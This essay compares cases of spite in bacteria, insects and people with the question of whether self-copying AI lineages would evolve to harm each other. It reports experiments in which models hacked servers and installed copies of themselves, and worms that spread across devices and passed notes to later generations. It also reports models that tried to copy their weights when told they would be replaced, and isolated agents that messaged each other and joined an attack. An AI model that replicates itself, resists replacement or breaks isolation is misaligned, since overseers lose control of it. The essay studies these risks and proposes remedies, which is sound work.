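Some colonies of the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* have one queen and others have many. The difference is associated with the gene *Gp-9*, which has two main variants, B and b. According to *A New Method for Distinguishing Colony Social Forms of the Fire Ant*, queens in single-queen colonies have only B-like variants, while all queens in multiple-queen colonies have at least one b-like variant.

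Workers help maintain this difference. Gardner and West describe how workers with the b variant use smell to tell whether a prospective queen also has it, and decapitate her if she doesn't. The evidence comes from experiments that Keller and Ross published in 1998. This is the best animal example of harm that depends on whether the victim carries a particular gene, rather than on general family resemblance.

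Workers do not produce the next generation of queens, so they have no offspring that could benefit from the killing. The queens they spare, which carry b, do benefit. If a queen with two copies of B dies and a queen with one B and one b takes her place, the number of copies of b among the queens rises by one. Foster and colleagues therefore class the behaviour as spite on both Hamilton's and Wilson's definitions. Their two other examples from social insects, in which workers eat one another's eggs or change the brood's sex ratio, meet only Wilson's definition.

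It is less clear how much fitness the killers lose. A worker that does not reproduce has little to lose, so this may be spite only in the weak sense, in which the actor gains nothing.

The mechanism is also uncertain. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* argues that the protein made by this gene probably doesn't enable workers to recognise the smell. That doesn't rule out a greenbeard, which can consist of several genes that ants inherit together. *Fire ant social chromosomes* describes a single inherited element that controls the two kinds of colony. The evidence for spite depends on the association between the variant and the killing, not on which gene in the element produces or detects the smell.

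### Fig wasps that fight for mates

Male fig wasps show why lethal fighting isn't enough to establish spite. In some species, the males have no wings and die in the fig where they hatched, while the females mate and then leave to lay their eggs elsewhere. Competition among the males is therefore extremely local, and Hamilton thought low relatedness might explain why some species evolved males built for fighting.

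*Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* describes a 2001 test of this idea by West and colleagues, who compared fig wasp species. After allowing for the evolutionary relationships between the species, they found no decline in fighting as relatedness rose. Instead, males fought more in species with fewer available females.

This fits selfish harm better. A male that kills a rival can mate with females the rival would have fertilised, and each female is worth more to him when there are few. Relatedness may make no difference because a male surrounded by brothers also competes with them, which cancels the advantage of sparing them, as in the models of limited dispersal.

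In the spider mite study, males fought most intensely at intermediate relatedness, much as the theory predicts for bacteriocins. But a male that defeats a rival may also gain matings. An intermediate peak therefore does not show spite unless the researcher has also ruled out a direct benefit.

### People who pay to harm rivals

Experiments with people have tested the effect of local competition more directly than the fig wasp comparison could. In *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (Barker and Barclay, 2016), people played games in which they could spend money to make other players lose more. Players competed for a prize either with two people nearby or with everyone in the room. Barker told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that 162 people took part and that players were willing to pay to harm their rivals when they competed locally but not when they competed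 with the whole room.

Harming a rival can improve a player's chance of winning in a small group but reduce it in a large one, as an invented example shows. Suppose each player has 10 points, and the chance of winning a prize equals a player's share of all the points. One player gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's. With three players, that player's chance rises from 33.3% to 34.6% (9 of 26 points). With 30 players, it falls from 3.33% to 3.04% (9 of 296).

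Harming a rival in this example is selfish because the payer has a better chance of winning even after paying. It would also be selfish in evolutionary terms if winning led to more surviving offspring, but the experiments measured money, not offspring.

Kinship also can't explain the difference between the two conditions, because changing the number of competitors changed the reward for harming them but not how related the players were. The same kind of person harmed others under one rule and not under the other, which is a flexible response to incentives. Showing evolved spite towards non-kin would require evidence of three things the experiments did not test: that people differ in a heritable tendency to harm, that they direct harm at those less likely to share that tendency, and that the tendency spreads because others who share it benefit.

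Two further experiments in the same paper strengthen the evidence for this behaviour but add no support for a bias against strangers. Even when players had earned their money instead of being given it, they harmed their rivals more under local competition. When competition was local, they were also more willing to harm members of their own group than outsiders, because they were competing against their own group.

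Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbour effect in humans*, also found that people across 51 nations invested more in contests against members of their own group than in contests against outsiders or strangers, especially when they thought resources within the group were scarce. This tendency didn't depend on whether they trusted and cooperated more with people of their own nationality. People can therefore favour their own group in general and still compete more aggressively within it than against outsiders.

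Local competition also makes people less willing to help. In *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (West, Gardner and colleagues, 2006), unrelated people playing the prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes cooperated less when competition was relatively local. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If two players compete only with each other, someone who gives up one point to give the other three falls four points behind.

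*Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could both help and hurt others. When competition took place within isolated groups, players often hurt people they did not know. When it extended across several groups, they rewarded those who helped and used harm mainly to punish those who contributed nothing, which supported cooperation. The amount of harm alone is a poor measure of spite because some of it may be punishment.

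In other games, people have often paid to destroy a stranger's earnings, but Watson and colleagues argue that the design of these games may exaggerate spite. Many let players only harm someone or do nothing, and in some the harm costs nothing. In their own online experiment, 346 people could spend points to raise or lower a supposed partner's score by three times as much. Participants tended to help overall, but they helped less after hearing that earlier players had been spiteful than after hearing that earlier players had been generous. No prize depended on beating the partner, so the result fits the view that people harm strangers largely when competition gives them a reason to.

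Barker suggested in the interview that people have probably evolved to recognise the scale of competition and adjust their behaviour. She gave the example of students, who compete with classmates when teachers grade on a curve but not when grades depend on absolute scores. This is plausible, but people could also learn from experience or work out which choice benefits them most. She also said that the study doesn't reveal the players' motives, so it doesn't establish whether any of them had a spiteful preference.

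### Which cases are spite

The cases differ mainly in whether the actor could gain directly and in how well researchers have shown that it harms less related individuals.

| Case | Could the actor gain directly? | Evidence that victims are less related | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that burst to release toxins | No, the cell dies | Clonemates are immune, while some other strains die | Spite |
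| *P. aeruginosa* making pyocin S2 | Negligibly, if the cell survives | Producers are immune, while cells without immunity die | Very probably spite |
| *Copidosoma* soldiers attacking other broods | No, soldiers are sterile | One experiment supports it; another found more attacks on closer siblings | Probably spite |
| Fire ant workers killing queens | No, workers leave no queens of their own | Victims lack the killers' gene variant | Spite, perhaps in the weak sense |
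| Male fig wasps fighting | Yes, through matings | Fighting does not decline with relatedness | Selfish harm |
| People paying to harm rivals | Yes, through a better chance of a prize | None | A response to incentives |

The evidence is strongest in bacteria because experimenters can change relatedness, remove the toxin and measure what happens over several rounds of selection. Researchers have good evidence that the killers among wasps and ants cannot benefit directly, but they have not let populations with and without the behaviour compete over generations.

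Accepted examples of spite in animals are rare partly because it is hard to prove in an animal that can breed. Sterile insects are convincing examples because they have no future offspring. A breeding animal might be just as spiteful, but a researcher would have to track its reproduction for the rest of its life to show that the spiteful act left it with fewer offspring overall.

Spite itself is probably also rare among animals. Watson and colleagues note that harming others is seldom the best way to help relatives, because much of the benefit goes to bystanders. Foster and colleagues expect spite to be more common between genes than between individuals, because negative relatedness arises more easily between genes. Besides *Wolbachia*, they suggest as examples genes that act through a mother to kill any of her offspring that don't inherit them.

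Examples of spite are easier to find in bacteria than in animals. Inglis and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly all bacterial isolates produced toxins called bacteriocins. Producing these toxins may not always be spiteful, but bacteria often grow in crowded groups of clones and inherit a toxin together with immunity to it, so they meet the conditions for spite far more easily than most animals do.

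## Whether AI lineages would evolve to harm each other

Copies of an AI model have more in common with bacteria than with wasps or ants. They are clones, there can be a great many of them, and several lineages could be crowded onto the same hardware. But bacteria copy themselves, whereas people still do nearly all the copying of AI models. Before selection could make AI lineages spiteful, copies would have to make further copies for many rounds and inherit differences in how they treat rivals. They would also have to compete for limited compute (processing power and memory) and direct their harm at copies that lack their own variant.

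### Selection by people

People often argue that natural selection will shape AI. They say AI systems already undergo selection, since companies copy the designs that succeed and drop the ones that fail. Selection favours whatever spreads, so in time the most common systems would be those that gather resources, avoid being switched off and deceive people when that helps them. Competition between companies and between armies would give people reasons to loosen their control. Software generations can be very short, so all this could happen quickly.

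Even if both parts are right, they lead to selfish harm, not spite. A system gains copies by taking over a competitor's work, whether or not related systems benefit.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) cites the philosophers Boudry and Friederich for the view that AI evolution will differ radically from biological evolution. They answer the argument above by comparing people's selection of AIs to breeding. A breeder who wants docile dogs doesn't let the fiercest one father the next litter, even if it would win every fight. They accept that the danger would be real if AI systems went feral and reproduced without supervision.

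Breeding can still favour harm, though. People have bred dogs and cocks to fight, and a company might prefer a model that undermines its competitors' models. Ranking models against one another in training could also favour those that harm their rivals. Breeders can also be fooled. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception. He suggests allocating compute by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement.

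### How far AI systems can copy themselves

The feral case requires AI systems that can copy themselves without help. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the separate steps. The seven leading models AISI tested could not yet do all of them. They were good at obtaining compute but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access.

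Later tests combined these steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a server, steal its login details and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, installed a copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In a further test, the experimenters started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with one instruction and didn't intervene again. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

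The researchers had made the servers easy to break into by planting a single weakness in each and adding no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention.

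In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a self-copying program on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. The program used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest chain of copies had seven generations, and the average was about five.

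In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests on cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a very large open-weight model called GLM-5.2 spread across all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, through an entry point the experimenters had left open. Models small enough to fit on such devices couldn't complete the whole process. Anthropic roughly projects that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

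Nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of AI systems outside a laboratory. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI agents have already broken into systems and broken out of containment, but likewise treats full escape as hypothetical.

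A population sustains itself only if each copy makes, on average, at least one working copy before someone removes it. A copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts would need about three attempts. In another of Air and colleagues' experiments, copies of a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of runs at the third step of the chain. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts. The machines would also have to stay as poorly defended as those in the experiments.

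### How many rounds selection needs

Five to seven generations would be too few for most variants to spread far. If a harming variant is past its tipping point and its carriers leave 20% more copies than other individuals, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. At that rate, the variant takes about 24 generations to go from 10% to 90% of the population. With an advantage of only 2%, it takes about 222.

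How long this takes depends on the hardware. At the pace of the chain from Canada to India, 222 generations would take a little over eight days. Household devices are much slower. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the smaller of the two models Anthropic tested took 28 to 51 hours just to get itself running on a device. At that pace, 222 generations would take about eight to sixteen months. During that time, defenders could change passwords, close entry points and disconnect devices, so a variant with a small advantage might never get the time it needs.

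### What a copy inherits

Because their weights are copied exactly, AI copies are better clones than bacteria, but selection cannot act on them until something makes them differ. In the experiments so far, any differences would have had to come from retraining or from the instructions and files copied with the weights.

Some ways of copying also break the line of descent. Air and colleagues found that agents sometimes downloaded the public version of the model from the website Hugging Face instead of transferring the weights they were running on. A copy made this way would lack any tendency to attack rivals that the parent's weights had acquired. A tendency that came from the instructions could still pass to the copy, because the agents copied those too.

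In other cases, the copier and the copy are different models. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved its 81% by installing Qwen's weights, since it had no access to its own. GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead. If GLM-5.2 had destroyed competitors, the freed space would have gone to Llama, and no tendency in GLM's weights would have become more common.

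Notes are a faster form of inheritance. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion parameters left the next generation notes on what had and hadn't worked. According to Centrum.cz, this raised the rate of successful installations from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Bacteria can't pass on what they have learned in this way. After a single encounter, an agent could write a note recommending the deletion of rival programs, and later generations would inherit it as easily as a note about installing software.

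But notes can also pass between lineages, because a rival that reads a note can follow its advice without descending from the agent that wrote it. If the harmful variant is in a note, relatedness depends on which agents have the note, so two copies with identical weights may be rivals.

Some agents might not carry weights. A comment in the online discussion *personality self replicators* describes an agent that consists of a prompt and some files and uses whichever leading model it can access. It can rewrite its prompt at will and switch models almost as easily, but it probably can't usefully retrain them. Two such agents could be rivals while running on the same company's model, and a test that compared weights would classify them as kin.

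### Descendants by design

Biological mutations are random and mostly small. Harris starts from the idea that AI systems will design their successors, which may have little in common with them. In his model, every program belongs to a branching tree of possible designs, and the population changes from one generation to the next according to

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

Here y lists how much of each program there is. F contains each program's fitness, the amount of compute people allocate to its descendants. Q contains the probability that a given program will design a given successor. People therefore decide which programs get to design descendants.

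Average fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program may design successors that are less fit than itself. But Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of descendants just like itself.

Harris notes that his model omits communication between AIs and doesn't let them change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people. This implies, although he doesn't say so, that the model can't represent spite. Each program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs exist, so an attack could lower the attacker's fitness but not the victim's.

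Suppose two programs copy themselves unchanged, each makes up half the population, and both have a fitness of 2. One then starts attacking the other, which lowers the attacker's fitness to 1.9. In Harris's model, the attacker's share of the population falls from 50% to 26% after 20 generations. If the attacks also lowered the victim's fitness to 1.7, the attacker's share would instead rise to 90%. The model leaves out this effect because a program's fitness in it doesn't depend on which other programs are in the population, so the model is no evidence that AI lineages would leave one another alone.

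Price's equation suggests a way for hostility to spread without meeting the conditions for spite. Its short form contains only the effect of selection. The full form, which Harris derives, adds a term for changes between parents and offspring. This term is usually small in biology, but it could be large when parents design their offspring.

Suppose 10% of the programs in a population attack rivals, and they leave 5% fewer copies than the others. Selection alone would reduce their share to about 9.5%. But if the other programs design 5% of their successors to be attackers, perhaps because they expect to need protection, the share rises to about 14% despite selection against attacking.

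### One copy or every copy

The rarity problem is greatest for a variant that arises in a single copy. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of hijacked devices as large as Kimwolf, an existing botnet, could run about 133,000 copies of a model. In a well-mixed population of that size, selection would favor one copy's attacks on its rivals only if they did almost 133,000 times as much harm to the rivals as to the attacker.

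An update can make the same variant common in an afternoon, so the variant never has to go through a rare stage in which selection would have removed it. If one lineage has half of the 133,000 copies and the update instructs all of that lineage's copies to attack, selection favors attacking even if it harms the rivals only slightly more than the attackers.

If the copies design their own successors, the result falls between these cases. Identical programs in similar situations tend to make similar choices. If each of the 66,500 copies in the lineage had a 30% chance of designing an attacking successor, the next generation would have about 20,000 attackers, or 15% of the whole population. For attacking to spread, an attack would then have to harm its victim more than 5.7 times as much as it harms the attacker.

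An update also helps copies recognise each other, because its sender can include a secret key for signing messages. The key, which serves as the marker, then arrives together with the attacking behaviour, like a bacterium's toxin and its immunity. Copies that later keep the key but stop attacking would be falsebeards, and the next update could correct them.

These advantages depend on a central source that controls the copies. Whoever runs the source then decides whether to attack, and can reverse that decision just as quickly. If selection acts at all, it acts among the sources, and there may be only a handful of them. Guan and colleagues' worm has no central point of control, because every captured machine with a suitable graphics processor runs its own copy of the model. Selection could act freely on such a population, but a new harming variant would have to start from one copy. Lineages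 that can easily avoid the rarity problem are therefore the least likely to evolve on their own.

A decentralised population could still escape the problem if competition were local. This could happen on one company's network where a single copy had founded a large group, provided that rivals were on the same network and freed machines went mainly to copies already there.

### When compute is scarce

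Removing a rival's copies yields more copies of one's own only if the rival was using something the lineage lacked, which is often not the case while a population is still growing. Starting from one copy, it takes about 17 doublings to reach 133,000, and until the devices run out, a copy that fights rivals loses time it could have spent copying itself to unoccupied machines. After a week, Guan and colleagues' worm had still not infected about a third of its small network, although it may have been unable to break into some of those machines.

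Compute can be scarce locally even when it is plentiful elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes attackers who break into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Two lineages using the same stolen account would be competing for a fixed quota. If either could easily find another account, it would have little reason to fight over this one. Heavy use also shortens the time an account stays usable. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials.

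Freed compute may also go to something other than AI lineages. When the lineage with 300 of 1,000 copies lost one copy to destroy three rivals, it got back about 1.2 copies because AI copies filled every gap. If half of the freed capacity went to customers running databases or websites instead, it would get back only 0.6. To end up with more copies than it started with, it would then have to destroy more than 5.7 rivals for each copy it lost, instead of 2.3. Destroying three would still raise its share of all AI copies, but that is of little use if the lineage itself is shrinking.

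*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of self-replication in which an automated process periodically shuts down services to reclaim their resources. An agent in this test might benefit from copying itself faster than the process removes the copies. Destroying another agent's copies would help only if the process left the freed resources available.

Scarcity is greatest on a single machine that has room for only one large model. A newcomer that deletes the resident model gets the entire space. Because the newcomer itself gets all of the gain, this harm is selfish, and it is advantageous however rare the newcomer's lineage is elsewhere.

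### Few rivals, many rivals and retaliation

When k lineages are equally common, the harm to a rival must exceed k − 1 times the attacker's own loss, so selection favors harm much more readily between two dominant lineages than among ten or a hundred small ones. The number of lineages depends on where one draws the boundaries. If two companies lead the market but many groups have retrained each company's model, the copies that share any one harming variant could be a small minority. Conversely, models from several companies act as one lineage if they all descend from the same open-weight model and keep a habit of sparing one another.

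The calculation so far assumes that victims don't retaliate. In the earlier example with three lineages of 300 copies, A raised its share to 33.37% by losing one copy to destroy three of B's. If B retaliates in the same way, A and B both end up with 296 copies, or 33.18% of the total, which is less than the third they started with. C, which stayed out of the conflict, still has 300 copies, and its share rises to 33.63%.

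Without C, A and B would still be tied at 296 copies each. Two dominant lineages can therefore fight for a long time without either falling behind, while the number of copies shrinks.

Retaliation amounts to an additional cost for the attacker. If A destroys three rivals for each copy it loses in the attack itself, and there are only two lineages, attacking pays as long as each attack provokes the loss of fewer than two further copies. With three lineages, the limit is half a copy. (This leaves out what retaliation costs B, which would raise both limits a little.)

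Selection will favour retaliation only if it also increases the retaliating lineage's share. In the example with three lineages, B's share after A's attack is 33.15%, and striking back raises it to 33.18%. With ten lineages of 300 copies, the same response would lower B's share from 9.91% to 9.89%. B would then do better not to retaliate, unless striking back prevented further attacks.

Whether retaliation prevents attacks depends on what causes them. An agent that can foresee retaliation may decide not to attack, but a copy that attacks out of a fixed habit will continue, and retaliation can only make the habit rarer over many generations. Deterrence should therefore work better among AI systems that reason about one another than among bacteria, provided that they can tell who attacked them. An attacker that passed itself off as C could get B to retaliate against the wrong lineage.

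### Copies and lineages as individuals

A copy that destroys itself to harm rivals is spiteful if the competing individuals are copies, and selfish if they are lineages. For AI systems, which one applies may depend on who does the copying. When a company decides how many copies of its model to run, the copies don't compete to reproduce any more than the cells in a person's skin do. Losing one to damage a competitor's product is then a business expense, and the harm is selfish if the company can run more copies as a result. In a computer worm, each copy spreads by itself, so one that gets itself deleted sacrifices all the copies it would have made. Only other copies with the same trait can make up for that loss.

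Some copies would lose little by attacking a rival. In Guan and colleagues' worm, machines without a suitable graphics processor can't run the language model, so they send their questions to one that can. Suppose a copy on a security camera could expect to produce only 0.1 further copies, but could give those up to disable a rival's central machine, making the rival lose five copies. The rival's loss would be 50 times the attacker's, enough for selection to favour the attack even if the camera's lineage made up only a little over 2% of the population. Such copies would resemble the sterile soldiers of *Copidosoma*, which also give up almost nothing when they fight. The worm doesn't make such attacks, and Guan and colleagues tested it without rivals.

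### Competing malware and evolved programs

Programs already remove competing programs from computers. Google's security researchers found an unprotected server with a system that used several language models to write and launch attacks on websites without a person directing each step. Help Net Security reports that the server also held scripts for deleting other attackers' webshells, small programs that give an intruder remote control. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes those attackers as rivals.

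This is selfish harm, because an intruder that removes the others has the website to itself and is less likely to lose it through someone else's carelessness. The reports don't suggest that the system copied itself, and the operator may have written the scripts, so the reports provide little evidence about what language models would do unprompted. The practice is also older than language models. Mirai, which took over household devices in 2016, shut down competing malware on the devices it infected. A spiteful program would go further and disable the whole device, losing its own copy along with its rival's, to reduce the competition its relatives faced elsewhere.

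Mirai's programmers designed it to remove rival malware. Every copy had this behaviour from the first day, so it never had to overcome the problem of starting out rare. Malware is good evidence that removing rivals can be advantageous, though it does little to show that copying errors and selection would produce the behaviour.

Programs that evolve in simulated memory come closer to that. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves with occasional random errors, and the system deleted old ones when the memory filled up. Some programs evolved into parasites, which lacked copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. But Tierra didn't let programs overwrite one another, and the parasites' behaviour was selfish too, because it gained them copies of themselves.

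In the game Core War, two programs usually share a block of memory, where they can overwrite each other, and one wins by making the other crash. People have bred very effective attackers for this game by mutating programs and keeping the winners. This doesn't test for spite, because the winner gets the whole benefit of destroying its opponent. A test of spite would need several lineages in the same memory, attacks that harm the attacker more than they help it, and room that the attacker's relatives could fill. It would also need a comparison in which the programs couldn't recognise their relatives, since the attacks should then disappear.

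### Hostility from reasoning

An AI system could also attack a rival because it has concluded that the rival is in its way. This requires no evolutionary history. A single copy can reach that conclusion on its first day, however rare its lineage is and whether or not the rival is related to it.

The behaviour in current models that most resembles a struggle for survival probably comes from their training and the situations they were put in. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told they would be replaced, and a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. The models had learned from human text and their developers' training, and the experimenters had put them in situations where copying served a purpose. They did not descend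 from a long line of programs that had survived by copying themselves.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Sourbut uses as his main example, is similar. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test they were taking was scored. They cooperated on a large scale and did serious harm, but for a practical reason, and the victim was a company, not a competing AI lineage.

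When language models treat others according to group, a few words in a prompt can define the groups, as the false family labels did in Del Giudice and colleagues' games. Such a bias could direct harm at a rival lineage if someone gave the models weapons and a reason to use them, but anyone who could change the labels could change the target.

One could tell reasoned hostility from evolved hostility by removing the reason to attack. An agent that attacks a rival because it needs the rival's processor should stop when it gets its own. An agent with an evolved habit of attacking might continue even though this harms it, as bacteria keep releasing toxin when no susceptible cells are left.

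Reasoning could also produce spite directly. An agent that cared about its lineage's share could estimate how much it would harm a rival, how much its own lineage would lose, and how many competitors there were, then sacrifice itself if it expected that to raise its lineage's share. It would also see how much of the gain went to bystanders, and might conclude that an agreement with the rival would leave both better off.

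## Training that rewards beating others

Evolved spite depends on relatives, who benefit when a rival loses. Training can favour agents that accept a loss to harm others, even without relatives, if developers reward them for outscoring opponents. Each opponent's loss then counts in the attacker's favour. The agents don't have to copy themselves or recognise anyone.

Suppose an act costs an agent 1 point and costs one opponent 3. If the agent's reward is its own score, training discourages the act. If the reward is its lead over the other players' average score, the result depends on how many players there are:

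| Players | Change in own score | Change in the others' average | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

With n players, the harm must be more than n − 1 times the attacker's own loss. The same threshold applies to a lone attacker in a small population.

A large field offers less protection against spite if developers keep only the top scorer. Suppose an agent has 10 points, its closest rival has 11, and three others have 5 each. If the agent gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the rival's, it wins 9 to 8, even though its lead over the average of the other four falls from 3.5 to 3.25.

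Relative scoring rewards harm only if agents can affect one another's scores. If models take the same exam separately, none can lower another's mark, so ranking them gives them no reason to harm one another. The problem arises in shared environments, such as games and markets.

### Selection on pairwise contests

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) give a general model of this kind of selection in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*. In standard models of evolutionary games, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average. In their model, individuals meet in random pairs, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. A larger gap between their payoffs makes the switch more likely.

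Let G be a table of what each strategy earns against every other. Its transpose, Gᵀ, gives what the opponent earns in the same encounter. Selection then acts as if the payoffs were

G − βGᵀ

where β measures spite. It is 0 when success depends only on how a strategy does in the whole population, and 1 when it depends only on the difference between the two opponents. (Morgan and Steiglitz write α. The β comes from Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*) The act that costs 1 point and destroys 3 has a value of −1 + 3β, so selection favours it when β is above one third. In general, β must exceed the cost divided by the harm.

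Morgan and Steiglitz illustrate this with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two individuals contest a resource. Two Doves share it, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks also get half each on average, but they fight and share the cost of the fight. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, the resource was worth 0.4 and a fight cost 0.6. The average payoffs below follow from these values:

| β | Hawks in the final population | Average payoff per contest |
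|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

A population of Doves would average 0.2. Selection on pairwise outcomes thus makes everyone more aggressive and worse off.

In this model, even a very rare spiteful type can invade a large population, because the winner of a contest can convert the loser to its own type and none of the gain goes to bystanders. Conversion also makes the behaviour selfish harm in evolutionary terms, since a Hawk's type gains a member even though the Hawk may earn a lower payoff than it would as a Dove. Morgan and Steiglitz call it spite because they measure the harm in payoffs. An AI agent trained this way would likewise give up points to make an opponent lose more.

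All this assumes that selection acts on local outcomes. Morgan and Steiglitz expect β to be small in nature, where success usually depends on the whole population as well. In training, developers choose how selection works. β is 1 if the winner of each match replaces the loser, and close to 0 if developers select agents by their average score against a large population.

Small groups give intermediate values of β. Karev describes a 2011 model by Hilbe in which individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of N. Rescaling the payoffs, which changes only the speed of evolution, turns the model into G − βGᵀ with β equal to 1/(N − 1). For groups of two, three, four and five, β is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. An act that needs β above 1/3 is favored in groups of two or three, neutral in groups of four and disfavored in groups of five, which matches our direct calculation of the lead.

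Karev also lets populations with different values of β compete. Selection favours β = 0 in one game and β = 1 in another, although both are prisoner's dilemmas. The difference seems to come from the payoff when both players defect, which is 1 in the first game and −2 in the second. Once everyone defects, each player gets 1 − β times that payoff, so a higher β shrinks a gain in the first game and a loss in the second. The result depends on which outcome the modeller scores as zero, so it is weak evidence that spite would increase by itself.

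### From harmful acts to spiteful preferences

Training might also produce an agent that values harming others for its own sake and keeps doing it after the scoring stops rewarding it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent powerful AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, has analysed how this could happen. The analysis is conceptual and reports no experiments.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences" that holds at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake. The definition covers a general wish to harm others, vengefulness, and hostility towards a particular group.

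One of their concerns is that the losses from conflict would deter spiteful agents less. Suppose two agents can split 10 points equally or fight, which destroys 4 points and gives the winner the other 6. An agent with a 60% chance of winning expects 3.6 points from fighting, so it should accept the 5 points from the split. If it also counts each of its opponent's points as −0.6 of its own, the split is worth only 2 to it, and fighting is worth about 2.2. It will then fight, even though both agents expect fewer points from fighting than from the split.

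Macé and colleagues suggest four routes by which training might produce spiteful preferences. The most direct is competition for the highest score. If hurting others makes an agent more likely to come first, an agent that simply wants to hurt them will do well in training. Games in which one player's gain is always another's loss would have the same effect.

Spite could also be useful as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will fight even when fighting leaves it worse off, they may give in to its demands. Games like Chicken, in which each player should yield if the other won't, could select for such agents. But this only works if others can tell what the agent wants. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences if nobody can observe them.

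An AI could instead learn spite by imitating people. If they retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, the AI may come to value retaliation.

The remaining route is faulty generalisation, in which an agent learns a sensible behaviour in training and then takes it too far. Suppose agents learn to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat prevents all betrayal during training, the agents never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. A misunderstanding after training could then set off endless retaliation.

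Macé and colleagues also suggest, in a few lines of an appendix, that something like kin selection might make AI agents hostile to outsiders. People's hostility to outsiders may have evolved partly because harming less related people benefited kin. AI agents trained in groups with some equivalent of relatedness could develop similar hostility if the groups compete for scarce resources or if developers select groups by their relative success.

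Developers might train two teams, each made up of ten copies of one model, and keep the model whose team scores higher. A copy that gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other team's would fall behind its teammates, but its team's lead would grow by 2 points. This is closer to evolved spite than a contest between individuals is, because the attacker's copies share the benefit. Whether the attack helps depends on the number of teams, not the number of agents. With five such teams, the same act would lower the team's lead over the other teams' average by 0.25 points.

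### Removing the reward for harm

The simplest remedy that Macé and colleagues propose is to select agents on absolute instead of relative performance. Giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's then always lowers an agent's score by a point, however few players there are.

Absolute scoring doesn't prevent selfish harm, though. If destroying an opponent's 3 points also let an agent collect 2 points from a resource they both needed, the attacker would gain 1 point overall. Another of their proposals, rewarding agents for benefiting others, would help here. In this example, adding more than a third of the opponent's score to the attacker's reward would make the attack unprofitable.

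Macé and colleagues also suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict, penalising spiteful responses to them, and removing examples of spite from the data that models imitate. Developers could replace games that have a winner and a loser with tasks that teach the same skills. But some safety methods need such games. In Debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the better answer.

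Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, so penalising every costly act of harm would be a mistake. Developers would need a way to tell an agent that punishes to deter others from one that enjoys the punishment, and Macé and colleagues had no such test.

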